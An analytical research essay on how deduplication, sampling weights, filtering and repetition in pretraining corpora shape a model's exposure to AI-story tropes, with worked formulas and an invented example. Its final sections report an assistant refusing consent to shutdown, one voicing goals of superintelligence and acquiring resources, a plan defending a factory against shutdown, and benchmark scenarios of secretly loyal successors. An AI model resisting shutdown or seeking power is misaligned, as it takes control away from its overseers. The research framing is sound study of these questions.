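One widely cited set of weights comes from TxT360, a dataset that the open-source project LLM360 released in 2024 and later used to train K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model. According to *K2-V2* (2025), the developers gave a web document a weight of 3 if its cluster had 2 to 5 members, 5 for 6 to 100, 8 for 101 to 1,000, and 10 for anything larger. They chose these values by judgement, with some help from small experiments.

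The table compares this rule with the alternatives, assuming one pass over the finished corpus.

| Copies in the crawl | Times trained on without deduplication | Times trained on after full deduplication | Times trained on with TxT360's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 50 | 50 | 1 | 5 |
| 500 | 500 | 1 | 8 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 | 10 |

The weights rise much more slowly than the number of copies, so the summary on 500 sites gets only eight times the weight of an uncopied one. For very small clusters, the rule adds back more copies than deduplication removed. For example, a document with two copies in the crawl goes into training three times.

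The size of a cluster also depends on how long a page has been online. TxT360's developers compared documents across 99 Common Crawl snapshots, and they regard a page's survival over many years as a sign of quality. A review of *The Terminator* that the crawler saved 60 times with small changes could get a weight of 5 even if no other site had copied it. So could the only review of an obscure novel. (Identical copies may count for less, because the developers removed about 17% of documents as exact duplicates before they recorded the cluster sizes.)

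Rehydration therefore favours documents with many copies, whatever story they are about. Famous stories benefit because people copy text about them more often and because the crawler favours well-linked sites, which are more likely to discuss them. A thousand independent reviews of *2001* don't form a cluster, so they don't raise one another's weights.

Copied pages make up a large part of K2-V2's training data. The shares listed in *K2-V2* add up to 37.4% of the pretraining mix for web documents with duplicates and 20.0% for those without. Most of the rest was code, academic papers, mathematics, Arabic text, and web pages with machine-written questions added.

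Dividing each group's share by its weight gives an estimate of the mix before repetition. Documents with duplicates would have supplied about 33% of the ordinary web text instead of 65%. The estimate is rough because the developers also used other features to set the mix.

### Different treatment of heavily copied pages

A rule that always gives more weight to larger clusters will favor legal boilerplate, which is some of the most copied text on the web. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025), a collection of web text in more than 1,000 languages other than English, therefore bases its weights on how often documents from each cluster size failed its quality filters.

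They gave a weight of 10 to the cluster size with the lowest failure rate and a weight of 1 to every size that failed more often than the collection as a whole. Other sizes got values in between. If the interpolation follows a straight line, the weight is:

*w* = 1 + 9 × (*g* − *f*) / (*g* − *f*ₘᵢₙ)

Here *f* is the failure rate for that cluster size, *g* is the overall rate, and *f*ₘᵢₙ is the lowest rate for any size. Suppose the filters reject 40% of documents with three copies, 50% of all documents, and 30% of documents in the cluster size with the lowest rate. A document with three copies would then get a weight of 5.5.

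Penedo and colleagues found that, in French and most of the other languages they checked, the filters rejected an unusually large share of the documents with no copies and of those with the most copies. Under this rule, a moderately copied review would get a relatively high weight. A plot summary in the most-copied group would get a weight of 1, whereas TxT360's rule might give it 8 or 10.

*Fine PT-PT Web* increases the weight with cluster size in its European Portuguese corpus but caps it for very large clusters, which it treats as spam or boilerplate. The weights are optional, so two models trained on the same corpus could have quite different exposure to a copied summary.

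### Whether copying is a sign of quality

People tend to copy text they find useful, and good pages tend to stay online, so copied documents are plausibly better than average. K2-V2's data fit this idea. Its developers picked out about 22% of the crawled pages as high quality. Using the same division by weights, I estimate that documents with duplicates supplied about 49% of the text in the high-quality group before repetition, compared with 24% in the rest of the crawl.

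The best evidence comes from experiments in which Penedo and colleagues trained a 1.46-billion-parameter model in each of nine languages and tested it on reading comprehension, general knowledge and reasoning. Rehydration generally raised the scores, even in languages where deduplication had helped little or not at all. They also trained models on documents from different ranges of cluster sizes, and the results closely matched the filters' failure rates. None of the experiments used English, the language of most writing about *2001*, but there is no obvious reason English should differ.

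Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2025), who built two small models at Salesforce, are more cautious in *xGen-small Technical Report*. Their own experiments also suggested that frequently copied documents are often better, but they consider the formal evidence limited. They mainly object to building the weights into a dataset before anyone trains on it. A new dataset may then score well because its developers repeated good pages, and other researchers can't easily separate that effect from the rest of the processing.

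To solve this, they stored the number of copies, snapshots and different sites for each document, and used these counts as one sign of quality among several. They also kept several versions from each cluster, so they could repeat a good document without using identical wording every time. For a plot summary, this could preserve both a version that explains HAL's motive and one that leaves it out.

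The developers disagree most about the largest clusters. K2-V2's developers found that clusters of 1,000 or more documents usually contained disclaimers, terms and conditions, and similar templates, yet they gave the largest clusters the highest weight. This weighting made little difference because clusters of more than 1,000 documents supplied only about 0.007% of the training mix. The heavily copied text that matters to the mix is in clusters of 2 to 100 documents.

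All of these experiments measure quality by test scores. A page about *The Terminator* may improve a model's general knowledge while making the mix of AI stories it learns from less balanced, and these tests would measure only the improvement.

### Extra passes over Wikipedia and books

Developers also repeat entire sources they trust. For GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI made about 3.4 passes over Wikipedia but used less than half of its filtered web crawl. A plot summary on Wikipedia therefore had several times the weight of the same summary on a blog.

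K2-V2's training mix included Wikipedia in two forms, which together made up about 1.8% of the mix. One was the ordinary articles, and the other was the same articles with a short abstract of every linked page added to the end. If, hypothetically, 500 articles linked to the page on HAL 9000, the model could train on that page's abstract 500 more times. A novel without a Wikipedia article gets no such repetition, so the method favours well-known stories even though it ignores copying.

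Rehydration could underweight Wikipedia in the same mix. When a curated document matched a web page, K2-V2's developers preferred to keep the curated version, but they gave curated documents with duplicates a weight of only 2. A Wikipedia article with 500 matching copies would therefore get less weight than a blog post with 500. In practice, more than 99% of the ordinary Wikipedia text in the mix is listed as having no duplicates. That is surprisingly high for a site that so many others copy, and may mean the matching missed most of the mirrors.

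Books make up a small share of these open mixes, and many of them are old. K2-V2's collection of public-domain books ends in 1919 and supplied about 0.08% of the mix. It can include *Frankenstein*, but not Čapek's *R.U.R.* or Clarke's novel of *2001*. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes trial mixes for midtraining in which books from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly out-of-copyright works, supplied 1.2% or 1.3% of 50 billion tokens. Repeating such collections adds little weight to modern AI novels. Companies that don't disclose their data may use newer books, and GPT-4's memorization of copyrighted fiction suggests that OpenAI's data contained a good deal of its text.

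The timing of the repeats can also vary. Nijkamp and colleagues trained first on the full range of text, then gradually shifted to the best pages, with the strictest standard at the end. They wanted the model to retain what it had learned from the best examples. A long essay on HAL that met the final standard could appear both early and late in training, while a forum joke would probably appear only early.

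### Quality and topic filters

K2-V2's developers picked out the best 22% of pages with a filter that combined a small model's judgement with a score for presentation, based on features such as headings, lists, tables and boilerplate. The selected pages averaged about 1,200 words, compared with 544 for the whole crawl. They contained about 20% of the crawl's words but made up 47% of the ordinary web text in the training mix.

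A fan wiki page about Skynet, with its headings and tables, could do well under such a filter. A one-line joke about HAL would probably do badly unless it was part of a longer page. The filter may therefore increase the amount of text that explains what an AI did relative to text that only mentions its name.

The filter's effect on film writing as a whole is harder to predict. If 22% of all pages pass but only 10% of film pages do, the proportion of film pages falls by more than half. If 40% of film pages pass, it nearly doubles. Both film figures are invented, and we can't tell from the overall 22% which is closer to the truth. A filter that looks for educational value could easily reject fan discussion while keeping an academic essay on the same film.

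*Olmo 3* reduces this problem by comparing pages only with others on the same topic. The developers sorted pages into 24 topics and used a separate procedure to decide how much of the mix each topic should supply. Within each topic, they discarded the 40% of text with the lowest quality scores and repeated the best text up to seven times. A review of *The Terminator* therefore isn't ranked against a chemistry textbook, but its final weight still depends on how much of the mix the developers give its topic.

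Even a large cut to film writing wouldn't necessarily change the balance between famous and obscure AI stories. If a filter removes 80% of the pages about each, the ratio between them stays the same. Famous films probably attract more professional reviews and long essays, which are more likely to pass the filter, but they also attract more of the short jokes and copied trivia that it is likely to reject. These accounts don't measure the net effect on the famous films' lead, which could grow or shrink.

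### Machine-written questions and retellings

A developer can also get more text from one page by asking a language model to rewrite it. *K2-V2* cites earlier work that rewrote ordinary web pages in several styles, including questions and answers. Five rewrites of a summary of *2001* would describe the same plot in different words, so deduplication based on wording would probably keep them all.

K2-V2's developers used a more conservative method. They had a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, write questions and answers about each page in their high-quality group, then added them to the end of the page. For a summary of *2001*, one question might be why HAL refuses to open the pod bay doors. The answer would state HAL's motive again, or supply a wrong one if the page didn't mention it.

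The developers had another model check question-and-answer pairs from 8,000 pages, and on average it judged more than 95% of the pairs to be fully supported by the text. When the developers read examples themselves, they found that the weaker questions were generic and some answers included invented details. A small error rate could matter for HAL, because many summaries leave out its motive and a model may guess at it.

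These expanded pages made up 15.8% of the pretraining mix, which also included the ordinary versions of the same pages. About three quarters of the expanded text came from documents with duplicates. The method therefore compounds the effect of rehydration, because a copied page that passes the quality filter gets both extra repeats and a set of questions that restate its contents.

Whether rewriting pages favours famous stories depends on which pages the developers rewrite. If they rewrite every page that passes a filter, a film with a thousand such pages gets a thousand sets of questions, whereas rewriting one summary of every AI story would add as much for an obscure novel as for *2001*.

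### The value of repeated text

Repeating a page in training helps a model less each time. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured how quickly the benefit falls. They trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, on data repeated different numbers of times, and tested how well each model predicted text it had not trained on.

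They assumed that each repeat is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. Adding up the value of all the repeats leads, after some approximation, to this formula:

*D*′ = *U* + *U* × *R*\* × (1 − e^(−*R*/*R*\*))

*U* is the number of distinct tokens, and *R* is the number of repeats after the first pass. *D*′ is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. The constant *R*\* controls how quickly repeated text loses value, and the researchers estimated it at about 15.39 from their experiments.

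Four passes over a text include three repeats. For one unit of text, the formula gives 1 + 15.39 × (1 − e^(−3/15.39)), or 3.73 units of fresh text, so very little is lost. Ten passes are equivalent to 7.81 units, and TxT360's other weights of 3, 5 and 8 are equivalent to 2.88, 4.52 and 6.62 units. The value can't exceed about 16.4 units, however often a developer repeats the text.

By this measure, one summary of *2001* repeated ten times counts for less than ten new texts of the same length. But the reduction is small enough that rehydration still gives copied pages a considerable advantage.

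The formula can't represent repetition that makes a model worse. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this happen in some runs but left the clearest cases out of their calculation because they expected better training settings to prevent it. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm by comparing each model's error with the error expected if none of its text had been repeated. Each additional pass over the text widened this gap by more than the previous one.

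In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (29 September 2026), Chai and Xiong found that the value of repeated text depends on how much text a model trains on relative to its size. A second pass was worth 87% to 102% of fresh text at every budget they tested. The average value of the repeats fell to half that of fresh text after four or five passes with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes with 300 tokens per parameter.

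At that larger budget, the repeats in an eight-pass run were worth about 65% as much as fresh text on average, so all eight passes were worth about 5.6 units. The older formula gives 6.6. With only five tokens per parameter, the repeats in an eight-pass run were worth nothing or did harm.

K2-V2 was trained on about 175 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, Chai and Xiong's formula for the half-value point, 2.7 × (tokens per parameter)^0.24, gives about nine passes, close to TxT360's maximum weight of 10. This is a long extrapolation, because they fitted the formula to models with at most 361 million parameters, while K2-V2 has 70 billion. They also trained their models without weight decay, a common technique that makes repetition less harmful.

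Most of these results come from repeating an entire dataset, whereas rehydration repeats selected pages among fresh ones. Chai and Xiong also tested such a mixture, repeating a randomly chosen part of the data. The harm was only about a quarter of what their whole-dataset formula predicted. For the same total number of repeats, however, repeating a small set of text several times did slightly more harm than repeating a larger set once. Training on a few heavily weighted summaries may therefore be less efficient than training on many lightly weighted ones.

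In separate tests on seven sources, repeating computer code hurt performance most, while repeating books caused no decline even after 16 passes. Repeating fiction may therefore do little harm, although the tests didn't include writing about films.

These measurements show how well a model predicts new text in general, not how strongly it learns one repeated plot. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, heavier repetition widened the gap between how well a model predicted its training text and how well it predicted new text. A tenth pass over a summary of HAL's refusal could therefore add little to the model's general ability while still making it more likely to reproduce that summary. The formula is a reasonable approximation for a single story, but it may understate the effect of repeating the same words.

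## Calculating effective exposure to a trope

One formula can combine the effects of copying, deduplication and repetition for every story in a catalogue and give each trope's share of the total exposure. Nobody has the data to use it on a real corpus, but testing it with invented numbers shows which inputs matter most.

### The formula

Effective exposure to a work is the amount of text about it that a model trains on, with repeats counted at less than full value. For a work *w*, it is:

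*E*(*w*) = Σ *n* × *ℓ* × *q* × *m* × *d*

The sum has one term for each kind of derivative text, such as reviews, plot summaries and jokes. For each kind:

- *n* is the number of documents in the crawl
- *ℓ* is their average length in words
- *q* is the fraction that deduplication and filtering keep
- *m* is the sampling weight, or how many times the model trains on each kept document
- *d* is the discount for repeats, or the average value of those passes compared with fresh text

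By the formula that Muennighoff and colleagues fitted, five passes over a text are worth about 4.5 fresh texts, so *d* is about 0.9.

Suppose a film has 1,000 reviews of 800 words, and the developer keeps 95% of them and uses each once. The reviews contribute 760,000 words. The film also has 5,000 copies of 300-word plot summaries. Deduplication keeps one copy from each cluster of 100, and the developer trains on each remaining copy five times. The summaries contribute 5,000 × 300 × 0.01 × 5 × 0.9, or 67,500 words. The crawl contained five times as many summaries as reviews, but the reviews supply 92% of the effective exposure.

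The trope share of a trope *t* is its part of the exposure to all AI stories:

*S*(*t*) = Σ *E*(*w*) over works with trope *t* / Σ *E*(*w*) over all works

### One hundred invented stories

Every number in this example is invented. A catalogue lists 100 AI stories: 60 about wrongful defiance, 15 about rightful disobedience and 25 about obedience. Two of the wrongful defiance stories are very famous, with 10,000 documents each. One of the rightful disobedience stories is fairly famous, with 2,000. Each of the other 97 stories has 10 documents, none of them copied. All documents are the same length, so *ℓ* cancels out, and repeats count in full, so *d* is 1.

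Before deduplication, wrongful defiance has 20,000 + 58 × 10 = 20,580 documents. Rightful disobedience has 2,000 + 14 × 10 = 2,140, and obedience has 250. Wrongful defiance makes up 60% of the works but 89.6% of the documents, while obedience drops from 25% to 1.1%.

The effect of deduplication depends on how many of these documents are copies, so the example has two versions. In both, the copies are in clusters of 100.

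In case A, 6,000 of the 10,000 documents about each very famous story are copies, and 1,000 of the 2,000 about the fairly famous one are too. Deduplication reduces the 6,000 copies to 60 and doesn't affect the 4,000 fresh documents, leaving 4,060 documents about each very famous story.

In case B, 9,900 of each 10,000 documents and 1,900 of the 2,000 are copied. Each very famous story keeps only 99 + 100 = 199 documents.

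The developer may then train five times on the document kept from each cluster, the weight TxT360 uses for clusters of this size. The last column of the table measures variety, as explained below.

| Stage | Wrongful defiance | Rightful disobedience | Obedience | Effective number of works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each work counted once | 60% | 15% | 25% | 100 |
| All documents | 89.6% | 9.3% | 1.1% | 2.6 |
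| Case A, deduplicated | 86.1% | 11.4% | 2.5% | 3.0 |
| Case A, clusters weighted by 5 | 86.4% | 11.2% | 2.4% | 3.0 |
| Case B, deduplicated | 65.8% | 17.4% | 16.8% | 21.5 |
| Case B, clusters weighted by 5 | 75.2% | 14.2% | 10.6% | 7.3 |

### Why the two cases differ

Deduplication removes more than half of the documents in case A but hardly changes the trope shares. Each very famous story still has 406 times as many documents as an obscure one, down from 1,000 times. In case B the ratio falls to about 20 to 1, and the trope shares come much closer to those in the catalogue. How much deduplication changes the shares therefore depends mainly on how much people have written about the famous stories in their own words, since deduplication by wording can't remove that writing.

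The same is true of weighting. In case A, it adds 240 documents to the 4,060 documents about each very famous story, which is negligible. In case B, it adds 396 to 199, which triples the exposure and reverses about 40% of the drop in the share of wrongful defiance.

The change between the two cases is abrupt. If 80% of the documents about all three famous stories were copies, wrongful defiance would still have an 85.5% share after deduplication. If 95% were copies, its share would be 77.7%. Even a small proportion of original writing about a very famous story is much more text than ten documents.

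Cluster size matters too. If the copies in case B came in clusters of five instead of 100, deduplication would keep 1,980 of the 9,900 copies, and wrongful defiance would have an 84.5% share, close to case A. TxT360 gives clusters of five a weight of 3, which would raise the share to 88.6%, almost what it was before deduplication.

Data on web pages in general suggest that neither case is absurd. Dividing the shares in *K2-V2* by their weights, then multiplying by the possible cluster sizes, gives a rough estimate that between 65% and 92% of that model's web text was in documents with at least one near-duplicate before the developers removed near-duplicates. The range is wide because the paper groups cluster sizes into bands, such as 11 to 100. However, about two thirds of the duplicated text that the developers kept came from clusters of two to five documents. If writing about famous AI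 stories were like the rest of the web, deduplication would change the trope shares much less than in case B. Famous stories may well have larger clusters than average, but nobody has checked.

A trope's share can also understate how much the amount of text changes. In case B, deduplication cuts the number of documents about wrongful defiance by 95%, from 20,580 to 978, but their share falls by only 24 percentage points. If a model's behaviour depends on the total amount of such text rather than its share, deduplication could have a much larger effect than one would expect from the shares.

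### The effective number of works

A corpus can cover 100 stories and still consist almost entirely of text about three. The effective number of works measures this. If *p* is one work's share of the effective exposure, it is:

*N* = 1 / Σ *p*²

The sum of squares is the probability that two documents drawn at random are about the same work (allowing the same document to come up twice). With 100 equally covered works, that probability is 1 in 100 and *N* is 100. Ecologists use the same calculation for species, and political scientists use it for parties in a parliament.

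Before deduplication, each of the two very famous stories has 43.5% of the documents and the fairly famous one has 8.7%. The squares add up to 0.387, so *N* is 2.6. A model trained on these documents gets about as much variety as it would from two or three equally popular stories. Deduplication raises *N* to only 3.0 in case A but to 21.5 in case B, where weighting then lowers it to 7.3. Weighting changes *N* more than it changes the trope shares because most of the obscure works also contain wrongful defiance, so shifting exposure from them to the two very famous stories only partly changes that trope's total.

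*Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same quantity to describe how many different meanings a training set contains. They note that this number can't be observed directly in a real corpus, so they estimate it from how similar documents are to their nearest neighbours. For AI stories the calculation is easier in principle, because titles and characters often identify the work. But *N* treats all works as equally different, so fifty novels that copy HAL's plot would count as fifty different works.

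### Discounts for copies and for similar texts

The example counted repeats at full value. With a *d* of 0.9, the weighted share of wrongful defiance in case B falls from 75.2% to 74.4%, too small a change to matter.

The discount matters more when a developer skips deduplication, because a model would then train on 100 copies of the same page. Under the formula from Muennighoff and colleagues, those copies count as about 16 fresh pages. In case B, the share of wrongful defiance without deduplication would therefore be 83.4% instead of 89.6%. In case A it would be 87.2%, because fresh documents supply most of the exposure there.

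Repeats can be worth less than this. About a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single pass over the same text gave worse predictions than the single pass. Order also matters, because showing a model the same block of text many times in a row was far more harmful than returning to it once per pass. Shuffling the corpus avoids most of that problem.

Newly written text may need a discount too, because the thousandth review of a film probably adds less than the first, even if no sentence in it is copied. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) supports this with a small experiment that trained an 8-billion-parameter model on documents asserting 40 false facts, varying the number of documents per fact. The model believed the facts at a rate of 0.08 with one document each, 0.28 with 100 and only 0.32 with 500.

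Kazdan and colleagues offer a possible reason. They measured the direction in which training on each of 1,000 web pages would change a model's parameters. The directions for a page and its translation were quite different in weak models but more alike in stronger ones. Texts with the same meaning may therefore act increasingly like copies as models improve, even when they share no wording.

Their theory includes a formula for the number of independent documents that a set of similar ones is worth. Applied to *n* documents about a single story, it becomes:

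*n*′ = *n* / (1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1))

Here *ρ* measures how similarly the documents affect the model, from 0 for unrelated documents to 1 for identical ones. Nobody has measured *ρ* for writing about a film, and two reviews are much less alike than a page and its translation. But even a small value has a large effect. In case A after deduplication, a *ρ* of 0.001 reduces the share of wrongful defiance from 86.1% to 71.0%, and a *ρ* of 0.01 reduces it to 61.8%, barely above its 60% share of the catalogue.

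Fame could still make a difference in strong models, because the formula estimates only how much new information the documents contain. A thousand reviews that all push a model in the same direction teach it little that is new, but they could still strengthen whatever they have in common, and that may be what matters for a question about behaviour.

Copies probably still deserve a larger discount than fresh writing. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared models trained on one sentence stating a fact, repeated in two formats, with models trained on restatements, questions and implications of the same fact. The models trained on repetition often gave roughly the right answer but did worse under strict marking when they had to apply the fact or combine it with others. If stories work the same way, a model would be better at applying what it learned from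 a hundred retellings of HAL's refusal than from a hundred copies of one summary. But the experiment tested facts, not plots or behaviour.

### Counting only text that tells the plot

So far, a joke that only names Skynet has counted as much as a full summary. Suppose that only 30% of the documents about the three famous stories tell the reader what the AI did, compared with 80% of those about obscure works, which people seldom mention in passing. In case A after deduplication, wrongful defiance then accounts for 82.5%, rightful disobedience for 11.8% and obedience for 5.7%. The famous stories lose more than half their advantage over the obscure ones, but they started so far ahead that the shares change only slightly.

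Leaving out the reason for disobeying could have a larger effect on the figure for rightful disobedience. If half of the remaining texts about rightful disobedience omit the reason, and we count those texts as wrongful defiance, then wrongful defiance rises to 88.4% and rightful disobedience falls to 5.9%.

Differences in document length would also change the result. *K2-V2* reports a median of 330 words for its web documents, with a quarter under 156 words and a quarter over 645. If documents about the three famous stories were half as long as the others, wrongful defiance's share in case A after deduplication would be 83.8%.

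### Adding a famous story of rightful disobedience

Suppose one of the 14 obscure stories of rightful disobedience becomes as famous as the two leading stories of wrongful defiance. The catalogue doesn't change, because the story was already on the list, but the text does:

| Stage | Wrongful defiance | Rightful disobedience | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents | 62.4% | 36.8% | 0.8% |
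| Case A, deduplicated | 61.5% | 36.7% | 1.8% |
| Case B, deduplicated | 58.4% | 26.7% | 14.9% |

In case A, this one story reduces the share of wrongful defiance by about 25 percentage points, whereas deduplication reduced it by 3.5. When a few works dominate a corpus, the shares therefore depend heavily on which stories happened to become famous, and miscoding one of those stories can change them more than miscoding dozens of obscure ones.

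The new story also makes obedience rarer relative to the other tropes, although nobody has removed any text about it. A developer who wanted to train a model on more examples of obedience would have to look at the amount of text about it as well as its share.

### Coding a story under two tropes

Some stories, like *2001*, fit more than one trope. Suppose the coder puts one of the two very famous stories under both wrongful defiance and obedience. There are at least three ways to count its 4,060 documents in case A after deduplication:

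| Rule | Wrongful defiance | Rightful disobedience | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful defiance only | 86.1% | 11.4% | 2.5% |
| Count every document under both tropes | 86.1% | 11.4% | 42.7% |
| Split the documents equally | 66.0% | 11.4% | 22.6% |
| Give obedience one document in seven | 80.4% | 11.4% | 8.2% |

The choice of rule can raise obedience's share from 2.5% to as much as 42.7%. When every document counts under both tropes, the shares add up to 140%.

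An equal split is simple but arbitrary. If most people who write about *2001* discuss the murders and few mention the secret orders, obedience should get much less than half. The last row assumes that one document in seven is about the order that the AI obeyed. Splitting the weight according to what people wrote about the story is the most sensible approach, but it requires reading a sample of the documents. Without such a sample, it would be better to report results under more than one rule.

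### Inputs that nobody has measured

Developers of some open models publish their deduplication rules and sampling weights, so *m* and parts of *q* are available for those models. Most of the other inputs are missing. Nobody has published how many documents in a training corpus are about each AI story, what fraction of them are copies, or how large their clusters are. Nobody has measured how many of them tell the plot or give the AI's reasons. The catalogue's division into 60, 15 and 25 is also a guess.

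Exact copies are easy to count. Nik Khah (2026, *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*) used a public search index to look up sentences in the training data of two families of open models, OLMo-2 and Pythia. Twelve famous lines, including the openings of well-known novels and phrases from the Gettysburg Address, had a median of 1,192 copies in the OLMo-2 data. Sentences from the middle of six classic novels, including *Frankenstein*, typically had tens of copies. Each lookup took about 30 milliseconds, so counting copies of HAL's refusal in the same corpora would be easy.

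These counts are minimums, because a curly quotation mark or a different line break prevents a match. They also differ greatly between corpora. For 747 sentences from the six novels, the rank correlation between the two corpora's counts was only 0.15. One sentence from *Moby Dick* appeared about a hundred times in the OLMo-2 data and about ten times in Pythia's, while one from the Sherlock Holmes stories appeared five times in the OLMo-2 data and 14 times in Pythia's. A careful count of AI stories in one corpus might therefore be a poor guide to another, although the most famous lines were common in both.

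The discount for a trope is the hardest input to measure. When Nik Khah compared how well pairs of models from the two families predicted the same sentences, the number of copies explained less than 1% of the variation within each book. Below roughly a thousand copies, extra copies made little detectable difference to how easily a model predicted a sentence. That result concerns exact wording, and measuring how strongly a model learns a plot would require training models on different amounts of text about the same story, some of it copied and some freshly written.

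In the invented corpus, three works supply 96% of the documents before deduplication. If real coverage is nearly as uneven, researchers could make a first estimate of trope shares without counts for every obscure novel. They could read a few hundred pages about each of the ten or twenty most famous AI stories and check how many copies of each page the corpus contains.

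## Whether exposure to famous stories shapes how models behave

Trope shares matter for AI safety only if they affect what a model does. The case that they do has four premises:

1. Famous stories supply most of the text about AI characters on the web.
2. They still do after developers have deduplicated, filtered and weighted that text.
3. A model forms expectations about how AIs behave, in proportion to how much text of each kind it trains on.
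4. Those expectations still affect the model after post-training.

Nobody has published the counts that would show whether the two premises about the corpus are true. Both are plausible, because people have written a great deal about a few films in their own words, and deduplication removes little of it. Researchers have tested parts of the two premises about models, and the results don't fit the phrase "in proportion" well.

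### A refusal of shutdown and a page about HAL

One piece of evidence involves HAL directly. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) examined answers from an early assistant built by Anthropic, which now develops the Claude models. When a user told the assistant that an experiment was over and asked it to consent to a shutdown, it refused, saying that it enjoyed living and learning. The researchers searched the pretraining data of a 52-billion-parameter model for passages that would make this answer more likely.

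The top-ranked passage features HAL and appears to come from *2010: Odyssey Two*, Clarke's sequel novel, since it includes the characters Chandra and Curnow. It is not the airlock scene or one of the quotations and jokes based on that scene. While counting down to an engine burn that will take the crew away, HAL says it enjoys working with people, regrets that they can't stay, and asks for their reasons. Grosse and colleagues describe this as pleading, but HAL disobeys nobody in the passage and later helps the crew escape. A catalogue that classified stories by defiance or obedience would probably list the sequel under obedience.

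The score behind the ranking, called an influence, estimates how the answer's probability would change if the developers added one more copy of a passage to the training data. In simplified form it is:

influence = *g*(answer)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(passage)

Here *g* is the direction in which moving the model's parameters makes a text more probable. *H* is a matrix that describes how fast the model's total error rises as the parameters move in each direction, so its inverse gives more weight to directions in which the error rises slowly. The score is positive if training on the passage would also make the answer more probable.

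Adding one more copy of a passage with a score of 1 would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7, and a score of 0.1 would raise it by about a tenth. In the 52-billion-parameter model, scores above 0.1 were rare, and no passage scored above 1 for any of the eight answers the researchers plotted. If the model's total error on the refusal (the sum of −ln *p* over every token) were 100, one more copy of a passage with a score of 0.1 would lower it to 99.9.

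The page from the novel explains almost none of the refusal by itself. Grosse and colleagues conclude that very many passages each contributed a little. A ranking of single passages therefore can't measure the effect of fame. A thousand jokes about HAL could together matter more than the novel, even if no joke ranked near the top. Measuring the effect would require adding up the scores of all the text about HAL and comparing the total with the totals for other stories, which nobody appears to have done.

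The rest of the top ten includes a man dying of thirst in a desert, aliens deciding whether to exterminate humanity, a list of canned replies for a chatbot, and a dispute over payment for a truck. In another passage, a household AI called Joe won't unlock the front door because its owner wants a takeaway, and tells him, "I'm sorry, Sam. I can't let you do that." This is almost the popular misquotation of HAL's line, but the excerpt never mentions HAL, so a count of pages about *2001* would miss it.

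For two other answers from the same assistant, the top passages came almost entirely from articles about the catastrophic risks of AI. In one, asked for its goals, the assistant replied that it wanted to become superintelligent and acquire resources. In the other, asked how a superintelligent agent would make a large number of paperclips, it produced a plan that included defending the factory against attempts to shut it down. If expectations about AIs come from text, they come from non-fiction as well as famous films.

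The researchers may also have missed more influential passages, because they scanned only a fraction of the corpus, though this was at least 10 million passages in most experiments. The scores describe small changes to a model near the end of pretraining, while the refusal came from an assistant that had gone through further training. The results do support a modest version of the third premise. They suggest that the assistant was imitating characters and descriptions from its training text at a fairly abstract level, since the researchers found no near-identical sentences to copy.

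### Models trained on more or less text about AIs

A direct test is to change the training text and measure how the model's behavior changes. Tice and colleagues did this with 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They trained one model on ordinary text and another on only the text that passed a keyword filter for AI. For the others, they added documents, written by language models, that show AIs behaving badly or well in high-stakes situations. These documents made up about 1% of the tokens when spread through all of training.

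The test has 4,174 questions. Each describes a situation and offers two actions, one of them misaligned but useful to an AI that wants power or survival. For example, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Random guessing would produce a misaligned answer 50% of the time. The added documents covered situations from 2,671 of the questions. The researchers held out the other 1,503 to test whether any effect would carry over to new situations.

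| Text about AI | Base model, covered questions | Base model, held-out questions | Post-trained, covered questions | Post-trained, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 39.6% | 41.0% | 38.8% |
| Filtered out | 30.9% | 21.7% | 31.4% | 25.7% |
| Bad AIs added throughout | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 19.1% |
| Bad AIs added in midtraining only | 67.2% | 59.8% | 46.8% | 41.3% |
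| Bad AIs added at the very end | 73.5% | 67.9% | 47.5% | 42.6% |
| Good AIs added throughout | 9.2% | 5.9% | 12.4% | 9.6% |
| Good AIs added in midtraining only | 6.0% | 4.3% | 20.2% | 19.9% |
| Good AIs added at the very end | 0.9% | 0.6% | 14.4% | 13.5% |

The percentages are shares of misaligned answers. For the post-trained models, the prompt included the sentence "You are an AI assistant."

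The gap between 45% and 31% is good evidence that ordinary web text about AI makes this kind of model worse on this kind of question. It isn't evidence about the film *2001*, because the filter removed far more technical writing and commentary than fiction. The questions also resemble essays on AI risk more than scenes from the film, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them from articles, podcasts and textbooks on AI safety.

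Ignorance of AI doesn't seem to explain the filtered model's misalignment rate, since guessing would have moved the rate towards 50% and it moved further away. On a separate personality test, however, the model's answers were close to random, and Tice and colleagues suggest that it had learned little about how an AI system should behave.

Documents about good AIs had a much larger effect than filtering, lowering the rate from 45% to 9% on the covered questions and from 40% to 6% on the held-out ones. Documents about bad AIs raised the rate by only six percentage points on the covered questions and did not change it on the held-out ones.

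### Why the added documents about bad AIs did so little

Perhaps the model had already trained on so much text about hostile AIs that more of it taught the model nothing. If so, extra copies of a common trope, such as another summary of *The Terminator*, matter little. The success of the documents about good AIs fits this explanation, because they gave the model something it lacked. When the researchers labelled a few hundred web documents to design their filter, they found only rare examples of AIs behaving well.

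However, documents about bad AIs had a large effect when they came late in training. A model trained on them only in midtraining chose the misaligned action 67% of the time. Another, trained on them only in a final stretch of a billion tokens, where they made up half the text, did so 73.5% of the time. Each model was trained on about 500 million tokens of these documents, compared with 5.5 billion for the model that had them throughout. If models had nothing left to learn from the trope, about a tenth as much of it shouldn't have had such a strong effect.

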